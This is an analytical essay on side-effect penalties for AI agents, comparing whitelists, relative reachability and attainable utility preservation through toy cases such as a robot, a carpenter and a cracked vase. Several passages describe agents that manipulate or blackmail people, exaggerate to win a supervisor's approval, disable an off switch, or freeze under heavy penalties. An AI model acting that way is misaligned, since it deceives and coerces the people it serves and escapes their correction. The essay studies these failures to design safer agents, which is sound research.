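Krakovna saw a different trade-off. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but permits manipulation, while comparison with inaction from the start prevents manipulation but permits offsetting. Krakovna wondered whether some combination could avoid both. Turner suggested dropping the list and penalising any difference from the changes that would have happened at each moment if the agent had done nothing. That might remove the incentives for stasis and manipulation, but it would tie the world to one course of events. Krakovna's counterexample was an agent that deflects an asteroid. Everything people do afterwards differs from a baseline in which the asteroid hit, so the agent has a reason to undo the effects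 of the rescue.

### How far the stepwise baseline helps

Whether relative reachability and AUP make an agent clingy depends on the baseline. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that agents under either penalty took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it when the baseline was the starting state, but not when it was stepwise. With the stepwise baseline, an event that is already going to happen appears on both sides of the comparison, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it. AUP can even penalise the agent for preventing it, because AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses.

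That is an advantage over the basic whitelist, but the evidence covers only changes that would have happened anyway. The sushi customer eats whatever reaches the end of the belt, and the person in the AUP tests paces back and forth regardless of what the agent does. The repaired whitelist failed when people changed their plans because of the agent, and nobody in these tests does that.

Suppose a robot has to unlock a workshop, and a carpenter will then come in and saw up some planks, which nobody can put back together. Krakovna and colleagues use inaction rollouts to detect delayed effects. Here the rollouts predict whole planks if the door stays locked and sawn planks if the robot unlocks it. If only the planks can change, sawing them makes half the states unreachable, so with a penalty weight of 10 the robot loses about 5 points for unlocking the door.

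The robot can do better by first hiding the saw in a cupboard. That takes one extra step and incurs almost no penalty, because the robot can put the saw back later. When it then unlocks the door, the carpenter can't saw the planks. Hiding the saw leaves the robot about 4 points better off. The rollouts therefore give the robot an incentive to prevent the carpenter from starting to saw, even though the stepwise baseline gives it none to interrupt sawing already under way.

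Without rollouts, the robot receives no penalty for the carpenter's sawing, so it can leave the saw alone. But it also isn't penalised for asking the carpenter to cut up the dining table, because the damage happens later and the carpenter does it. A designer who chooses the length of the rollout is therefore choosing a place on Turner's continuum, perhaps without realising it.

AUP's usual formula, by contrast, gives only a small penalty for unlocking the door. Suppose the robot's auxiliary goal is to keep the planks whole. The formula compares how well the robot could achieve that goal after unlocking the door with how well it could after waiting. The two values are close because the robot could lock the door again a moment later. The carpenter is free to work only because the robot could still intervene, which is slightly unsettling. If the carpenter were too fast to stop, the penalty would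 be large. The version of AUP that looks ahead over several steps in which the robot does nothing has the same problem as the rollouts.

AUP offers some protection against manipulation. A robot that blackmailed the carpenter into obeying it could achieve more under many auxiliary goals, and AUP penalises that gain. But if the carpenter already does whatever the robot asks, one more request gives the robot no new ability, so AUP doesn't penalise the request.

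### Counting other people's options

Another approach is to measure what other people can still do, without determining who caused each change. A robot that hides a carpenter's saw then gets a penalty, because the carpenter can't work. It needn't get one when somebody breaks their own vase on purpose, because they can still get what they want.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes an early version, in which an agent estimates how well another agent will do by imagining itself in the other's place. This needs no separate description of the other agent's goals. But it assumes that the two agents want at least some of the same things, so an agent without an allergy would still learn nothing about the cook who has one.

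*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines several kinds of side effect for agents that plan with explicit facts and rules. One method minimises the number of facts the plan changes, much as an empty whitelist would. Another minimises the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach, given a list of goals each agent might have. A third counts the goals that become unreachable for people who follow particular habits. If the robot moves the saw to an unlocked cupboard, the second method might count no lost goals, because the carpenter could still find the saw. The third would count a lost goal if the carpenter only ever looks on the bench.

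Alamdari and colleagues' considerate agent, which disinfected the kitchen for a cook with an allergy, includes other agents' expected rewards in its own reward. In the same tests, it also took one extra step to close the fridge so that the salad ingredients wouldn't spoil, and another to start heating the oven, which saved the next cook two steps.

In those tests the agents took turns. Alamdari and colleagues also had two agents work at the same time in a small world with a single key. Each had to collect wood, a hammer and the key, make a box in a locked factory, and leave. Each agent lost 1 point per step. The second agent followed a fixed policy, and the first learned its own policy under different weights on the second agent's reward.

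| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it will return the key if it gives the second agent's points a weight even slightly above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points to save the second agent 8, which leaves their total unchanged. When the agents took turns, very high weights lowered the total, because the first agent lost more points by carrying wood and a hammer to the factory than the second agent gained.

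These results are encouraging because a very small weight prevented most of the harm, so a designer could set the weight badly wrong and still get the key back. But the agent knew exactly what the other agent wanted. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong estimate of people's values could lead the agent to harm them, and that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. The agent may also have a reason never to finish, because it is scored on other people's prospects only when it does.

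A variant needs less knowledge of what people value. It rewards the agent according to how many others will still be able to start a particular task. In the test, five other agents might need a key to a mail room to collect a package, but some couldn't enter certain rooms where the agent could leave the key. With a weight of 1 on their ability to collect the package, the agent left the key in the nearest place, which two of the five could reach. At 5 it chose a place four could reach, and at 25 it walked to the common area, where all five could get the key.

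Both versions reward an agent for helping people as well as for not harming them. Alamdari and colleagues also tried discouraging only harm, by ignoring any improvement on the starting state. In their test, six agents wanted to play with a doll. An agent rewarded for the others' average prospects moved the doll closer to most of them. An agent penalised only for making things worse returned the doll to its original place, because moving it would have left one agent worse off.

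An agent that counts other people's prospects can still have a reason to restrain somebody. In another test, three agents had to reach an exit, and the shortest path crossed the second agent's garden. The second agent lost 20 points for each trespass. When the first agent gave the second no weight, it walked through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it went around. With a weight of 10, a trespass by the third agent would have taken 200 points from the first, so the first used 50 points to build a fence that protected the garden and forced the third agent to take the longer path. A good neighbour might do the same, but the first agent could make this decision only because somebody had set how much each of the others mattered.

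## Which design allows useful changes that nobody has demonstrated

A robot that damages nothing and leaves people alone is of limited use if it never improves anything. People want machines partly because machines may find better ways of doing things, and people can't demonstrate an improvement they haven't thought of yet.

### Mending a cracked vase

Suppose a household robot has to arrange flowers for dinner. The only vase is cracked and drips on the floor, so the robot could use a jug instead. It then finds it can mend the vase with glue, which no demonstration showed. Using the mended vase would earn 5 more points than using the jug, after allowing for the extra time.

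Under the learned whitelist, the repair is penalized because "cracked vase to whole vase" isn't on the list. If the robot shifts 0.8 of its belief from "cracked vase" to "whole vase" and the penalty weight is 10, the penalty is 8 points, so the robot uses the jug. At a weight of 5, the penalty is 4 points, and the robot mends the vase. It still has no reason to break a vase on a shortcut that saves 2 points, since the penalty for that would also be 4 points.

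This works only because the repair is worth more than the shortcut. Neither transition is on the whitelist, so both receive the same penalty. If the repair were worth 1 point, no penalty weight would allow it and still protect the vase. TurnTrout had criticized older measures for penalizing agents equally for breaking vases and for fixing them, but a whitelist corrects that fault only for repairs that somebody has demonstrated.

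Under the strict whitelist, the robot may not mend the vase until the user agrees. It has a reason to ask, because if the answer is yes, mending the vase is part of its best plan and carries no penalty. But if the robot's task were the laundry, the repair wouldn't help with any of its plans, so it would never ask, however much the user might like the vase mended.

In the version of relative reachability that counts only losses, the penalty for mending a cracked vase depends on how the designer describes the vase. If the vase is either whole or cracked, mending it carries no penalty, because the robot could crack it again. If the states also record glue, the robot can never get back to a cracked vase that nobody has glued. It loses one state in three, so the penalty is 3.3 points at a weight of 10.

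AUP penalizes gains in attainable utility as well as losses. Suppose the robot's auxiliary goals are polishing the floor and arranging flowers, with attainable utilities of 10 and 8. Mending the vase stops the drips and raises these utilities to 14 and 10. The average change is 3, so the penalty is 3λ. The robot received the same penalty for breaking a vase, when the second value fell from 8 to 2 and the first did not change.

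The penalty of 3λ assumes that the robot couldn't get the same gain by waiting. If it could mend the vase just as well one step later, the values after a no-op already include the repair. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would be 13.86 and 9.9, and the penalty would be only 0.12λ. The penalty is the full 3λ if the owner is about to throw the vase away. It is also 3λ if the robot learned its auxiliary values before it knew about the glue, as the SafeLife agents learned theirs before their real task, so AUP can penalize an agent's newest discoveries most heavily.

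| Design | Cost of mending the vase | Does the robot mend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned whitelist, weight 10 | 8 | No |
| Strict whitelist | None once the user agrees | Only with permission |
| Relative reachability, losses only, weight 10 | 0, or 3.3 if the states record glue | Yes |
| AUP, weight 1 | 3, or 0.12 if the repair can wait | Yes |

The weights are on different scales, so the table can't rank the designs by the size of the penalty.

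Relative reachability penalizes an agent less for breaking a vase if the agent knows how to mend it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Krakovna about an agent that could fix the vase it broke. Krakovna answered that with discounting the agent still incurs a penalty, because it needs more time to reach any state with a whole vase.

But that penalty can be very small. Suppose a repair takes 10 steps and the discount factor is 0.99. Before the robot knew about glue, cracking a vase put half the states out of reach, and the penalty was 5 points at a weight of 10. Now that it can mend the vase, the states with a whole vase have a reachability of 0.90 after a crack, so the penalty is about half a point. The shortcut saves 2 points, so it is worth taking, and with the stepwise baseline the robot has no reason to mend the vase afterwards. Under the learned whitelist, the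 penalty for breaking the vase is 8 points whether or not the robot can repair it.

Repairs often make things worse before they make them better, which is a problem for designs that use rollouts. Lindner and colleagues point out that the usual rollout assumes the agent does nothing after its next action, so an agent that considers jumping can't account for its landing. Suppose the robot has to break the vase along the crack and spread glue on the edges before it joins the pieces. In the rollout from that point, the glue sets while the pieces lie apart, so the robot incurs the penalty for ruining a vase it was about to mend. Lindner and colleagues suggest rollouts in which the agent continues its current policy.

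### Why AUP penalizes gains

Turner and colleagues penalize gains because people must also stay able to correct the agent. They admit that this penalty seems confusing at first, since nobody minds an agent getting better at the right goal. But in the off-switch tests, a penalty on losses alone left agents free to disable the switch, and a penalty on gains discourages this.

Unfortunately, an agent that repairs something and an agent that gains power can show the same changes in attainable utility. Lindner and colleagues write relative reachability and AUP in one general form:

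**d = Σ wₓ · f( Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(b) )**

Here Vₓ is the value of a state for goal x, wₓ is the weight of that goal, s′ is the resulting state and b is the baseline. In AUP, f takes the absolute value, while in relative reachability, f keeps only decreases. The table applies three choices of f to the robot's two auxiliary goals. The last column is an invented compromise that counts gains at a quarter of their size.

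| What the robot does | Changes in value | Losses only | All changes | Gains at a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 0 and −6 | 3λ | 3λ | 3λ |
| Mends the vase | +4 and +2 | 0 | 3λ | 0.75λ |
| Copies the key to every room | +4 and +2 | 0 | 3λ | 0.75λ |

No choice of f can separate the last two rows, because their changes in value are identical. The weights could separate them if the designer added a heavily weighted goal, such as entering locked rooms. But the designer would then have to know which abilities are dangerous, and AUP was supposed to make that unnecessary.

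The designer therefore has to choose between letting the agent improve things and making it harder for the agent to gain power. Counting only losses seems the better choice for a robot that can do little except housework. If an agent could resist shutdown, limiting its power matters more than a few missed repairs.

Turner later considered using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal, to penalize gains in power directly. The agent would then lose reward for becoming better able to do its task. A critic objected that this version can't prevent side effects even in principle. It can also discourage useful changes. The flower-arranging robot would lose reward for mending the vase, because the repair would help with its task.

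A penalty that counts only losses doesn't allow every improvement either, because many useful changes destroy something. For example, such a penalty stopped Tong and colleagues' agent from smashing vats to rescue people.

Under Overman and Bayati's version of the penalty, an unusual action can pass if reviewers score it close to the safe fallback, so novelty alone adds no penalty. However, a reviewer who rates the action safer than the fallback increases the penalty as much as one who rates it less safe by the same margin.

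### Tiles and traffic lights

Under the learned whitelist, a supervisor could keep the agent from being penalized for the repair by demonstrating it, but nobody can demonstrate everything. The agent has to generalize from what it has seen, and Shah doubted that it could do so safely.

Shah's example was an agent that may paint any tile any colour. The whitelist needs a separate entry for each change from one colour to another, which makes 90 entries for ten colours, and the demonstrations won't include them all. The agent could fill the gaps by assuming that if it may turn a red tile blue, it may also turn a blue tile red. But an agent that controls traffic lights could likewise infer "green to red" from "red to green". A real light does have to turn red again, but presumably it should show amber first.

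Turner replied that the designer might have to accept a penalty for colours that nobody had demonstrated. In the latent-space version, whitelisting one paint job might lower the penalty for similar ones without removing it. Turner didn't see how to expect sensible generalization beyond that, given the traffic-light example, and wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

The latent-space formula can give a harmless reversal the same penalty as a dangerous one. Suppose any two colours are one unit apart and the list contains only "red tile to blue tile". Painting a red tile yellow then costs 1, because the starting points match and the end points are one unit apart. Painting a blue tile red is harmless but costs 2, because the starting points are also one unit apart. If the list for the traffic lights contains only "red to green", turning a green light red is dangerous and also costs 2, because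 the distances are the same.

More demonstrations would probably help. If an agent has seen tiles change colour in many different orders, and thousands of lights that never went straight from green to red, it has some evidence that the order matters only for lights. But such demonstrations don't help the robot with the glue, because it has never seen a repair of any kind.

The strict whitelist includes Shah's leap by definition, since it lets the agent change a free feature in any way. This suits tiles but not traffic lights, because once a light's colour is free, the agent may change it in any order.

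Relative reachability and AUP avoid the dilemma because they don't sort changes into kinds. A robot with enough paint can restore any tile to its old colour, so the penalty for repainting is small. If a sudden red light would cause a crash, a good enough rollout would include the wrecked cars. These designs need an accurate model of how drivers behave, which may be hard to build, but nobody has to decide how far a permission extends.

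### How a list can grow

Turner conceded that a whitelist could leave people "stuck in a tolerable yet sub-optimal future". Krakovna was similarly concerned that in complex tasks, a whitelist may stop the agent from finding solutions the designers hadn't foreseen if they don't know exactly what they want it to do. Turner thought this fairly harmless as long as the agent could ask for permission.

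*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives a theoretical result about an idealized agent that plans pessimistically and learns from a mentor. With a probability as high as the designer likes, the agent avoids causing any unprecedented event in a chosen class, and nobody has to define which events are bad. It also does at least as well as its mentor, so its pessimism doesn't make it helpless. But the guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones, so if repairs are in the chosen class and have no precedent, the agent avoids mending the vase. The method is also practical only for very simple models of the world.

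Turner's remedy is to let the whitelist grow after training. If the agent notices that several rewarding plans need the same unlisted transition, it can propose adding that transition. Turner wanted the agent to be indifferent to whether the supervisor approves, so that it would have no reason to manipulate the supervisor.

It is hard to make the robot indifferent to the supervisor's answer. If approval lets the robot earn 5 more points, the robot has a reason to give up as many as 5 points to get it, perhaps by exaggerating the leak. The designer could give the robot the same 5 points after a refusal, but then it would earn them just by asking and would have a reason to invent proposals. If the designer instead cancelled the 5 points after an approval, the robot would have no reason to ask or to mend the vase. This problem doesn't arise for Zhang and colleagues' robot, because their method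 assumes that the user's answers are fixed before the robot asks.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a rule that could avoid some of this. The system would ask the designer for feedback whenever the impact penalty is high, instead of just subtracting the penalty. They think this would be especially useful when the penalty conflicts with the task reward, as it does when the robot would be rewarded for mending the vase. The rule would also let relative reachability and AUP learn about good changes, so whitelists aren't the only designs that can benefit from asking for permission.

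Language-model agents may need special training to ask questions. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, training on negative examples didn't teach any of the models to ask when a new task referred to an ambiguous contact. The paper also cites earlier work in which agents had to see examples of good clarifying questions before they could deal with vague requests. An agent that has learned only what to avoid therefore probably won't propose useful additions to its whitelist.

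Approvals can also go wrong. An owner who lets the robot mend a kitchen vase has also let it glue an antique the owner wanted left as it was. Turner expected such mistakes even if supervisors took extreme care. Turner thought the agent itself should notice that an outcome might not be what people wanted and check with them first. To do that, it would need to know a good deal about what people want.

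### Dai's objection: some tasks change almost everything

Wei Dai, commenting on the whitelist post, argued that in the long run an AI will need a detailed model of people's values anyway, because people will give it tasks that can't avoid having many side effects, such as making money or winning a war. To make money acceptably, it has to know that hacking a bank is wrong but exploiting some quirks of the stock market is fine. In a war, it has to spare civilians without valuing their lives so highly that an enemy can win by using them as human shields. Dai concluded that an AI with such a model could also use it for simple tasks, so it wouldn't need a separate method for avoiding side effects.

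Turner replied that Dai was assuming an AI whose values were already right. Designers may not know whether they have achieved this, so they might want a limit on impact for the same reason that they want an off switch. This is a good reason to have a limit, but the limit still has to let the AI do its job, and in Dai's examples a low limit would stop most of the work.

Another researcher suggested translating the AI's model of the world into terms people understand. Designers could then list the effects of a plan, score them, and check that the list explained all of the plan's consequences. In a war, for example, the researcher would give the AI specific military objectives rather than the general goal of winning.

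Dai doubted that the scoring could work without a full account of human values, because it would have to permit inventing and selling useful gadgets but rule out Ponzi schemes and gadgets that might catch fire. The researcher answered that designers could use the scores to express caution, because they may want an AI neither to cause an event nor to prevent it. For example, they might not want an advertising system to swing an election either way. But the researcher admitted that this plan moves most of the problem into the translation.

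Dai returned to the subject in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion Turner started. Dai thought AUP seemed to aim only at preventing catastrophes, a lower standard than preventing harmful side effects. If AUP were all that made an AI safe, people couldn't safely ask the AI to invent a better widget, because it might still cause harm short of a catastrophe. They would have to save it for preventing worse disasters, where such harm might be worth risking.

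Lindner and colleagues give a more concrete example of why the size of a change isn't enough. An AI runs a chemical plant, and its impact penalty depends on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases 10 tonnes of oxygen a day and another releases 2 tonnes of poison, while both make the same amount of the product. The AI prefers the poisonous reaction if the penalty has any positive weight, and it shuts the plant down if the weight is high enough. The example is a little unfair to relative reachability and AUP, since neither measures mass, and poisoning a river could reduce what the AI could do there later. But those measures would penalize the poison only if it affected the AI's own options.

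In the same example, the AI might discover a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost. People would want the AI to use it, but capturing carbon earns no task reward, so even a tiny penalty would stop the AI. Counting only losses could remove the penalty, but neither that nor the future-task method gives the AI a reason to act. Each of these designs can at best permit an unexpected improvement, and the task reward has to supply the reason to make it.

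### Shah's three requirements

Shah described the difficulty more generally in a March 2019 issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*. An impact measure should not depend on human values, should prevent every catastrophe, and should leave the AI able to do useful things. Shah thought all three would be hard to meet together because the first two conflict strongly with the third. Researchers had concentrated on the first two and usually said little about usefulness.

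Shah gives the example of an agent that can earn at most 1 point from its task and earns 0 by doing nothing. If a designer puts a penalty of 2 points on every course of action except doing nothing, the best the agent can get by acting is −1, so it does nothing. Turner had published a long list of properties that a good impact measure should have, and Shah argued that this useless penalty had nearly all of them. Turner later agreed that Shah's three requirements were about right.

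Shah also argued that some catastrophes might involve very little physical change. If people had cared enormously about staying better than machines at games, the Go-playing program AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, and a measure would have to take people's values into account to prevent it. Turner replied that people could still have switched AlphaGo off and beaten it, and that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. This answers the example well, because human goals are rarely so fragile, but it doesn't show that a measure can prevent real catastrophes while still permitting useful work.

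Turner said that nobody had named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, and warned against declaring a problem impossible after so little work on it. Shah tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people as such a goal, partly because others might use the design to build a dangerous AI. Shah had no proof that the three requirements conflict, but wanted anyone proposing a new measure to explain why the argument for a conflict didn't apply to it. This request is reasonable, especially since the SafeLife agent stopped moving when its penalty weight was too high.

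Paul Christiano asked what low impact would mean for an AI that helps people manage a complicated and fast-changing world. Such an AI is supposed to have large effects, and Christiano expected things to go wrong gradually, as people lost track of what was happening. In that case the bad outcomes might not involve more change than the good ones. Turner hoped that limiting how much each AI could change the world would at least slow this process.

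Krakovna responded to Shah by giving up the first requirement. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna agreed that a useful measure probably can't ignore human values, and cited Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The loss matters only if the water was special to somebody, and a general measure of reachability can't determine whether it was. Krakovna thought a measure could still be worthwhile if it needed less information about people's values than an AI would need to learn all of them. Keeping the limit on impact separate from the rest of the reward might also make the reward easier for people to inspect.

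Filan was less hopeful. The heat from running any useful computer changes the weather, when people meet and which children they have. To ignore such effects, a measure has to describe the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge it. Filan suspected that teaching an AI those terms would take as much human input as teaching it values, in which case designers could skip the impact measure. Filan called this an impression more than a belief.

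Krakovna's best evidence against that view is a method by Shah and colleagues that needs no human input beyond the state the agent finds the world in. An intact vase in a busy house suggests that people have avoided breaking it. The method should therefore be good at finding things to leave alone, but less helpful with improvements that people had no way to make. A cracked vase on a shelf gives the agent little evidence about whether to mend it, because the owner may like it as it is or may never have had the right glue.
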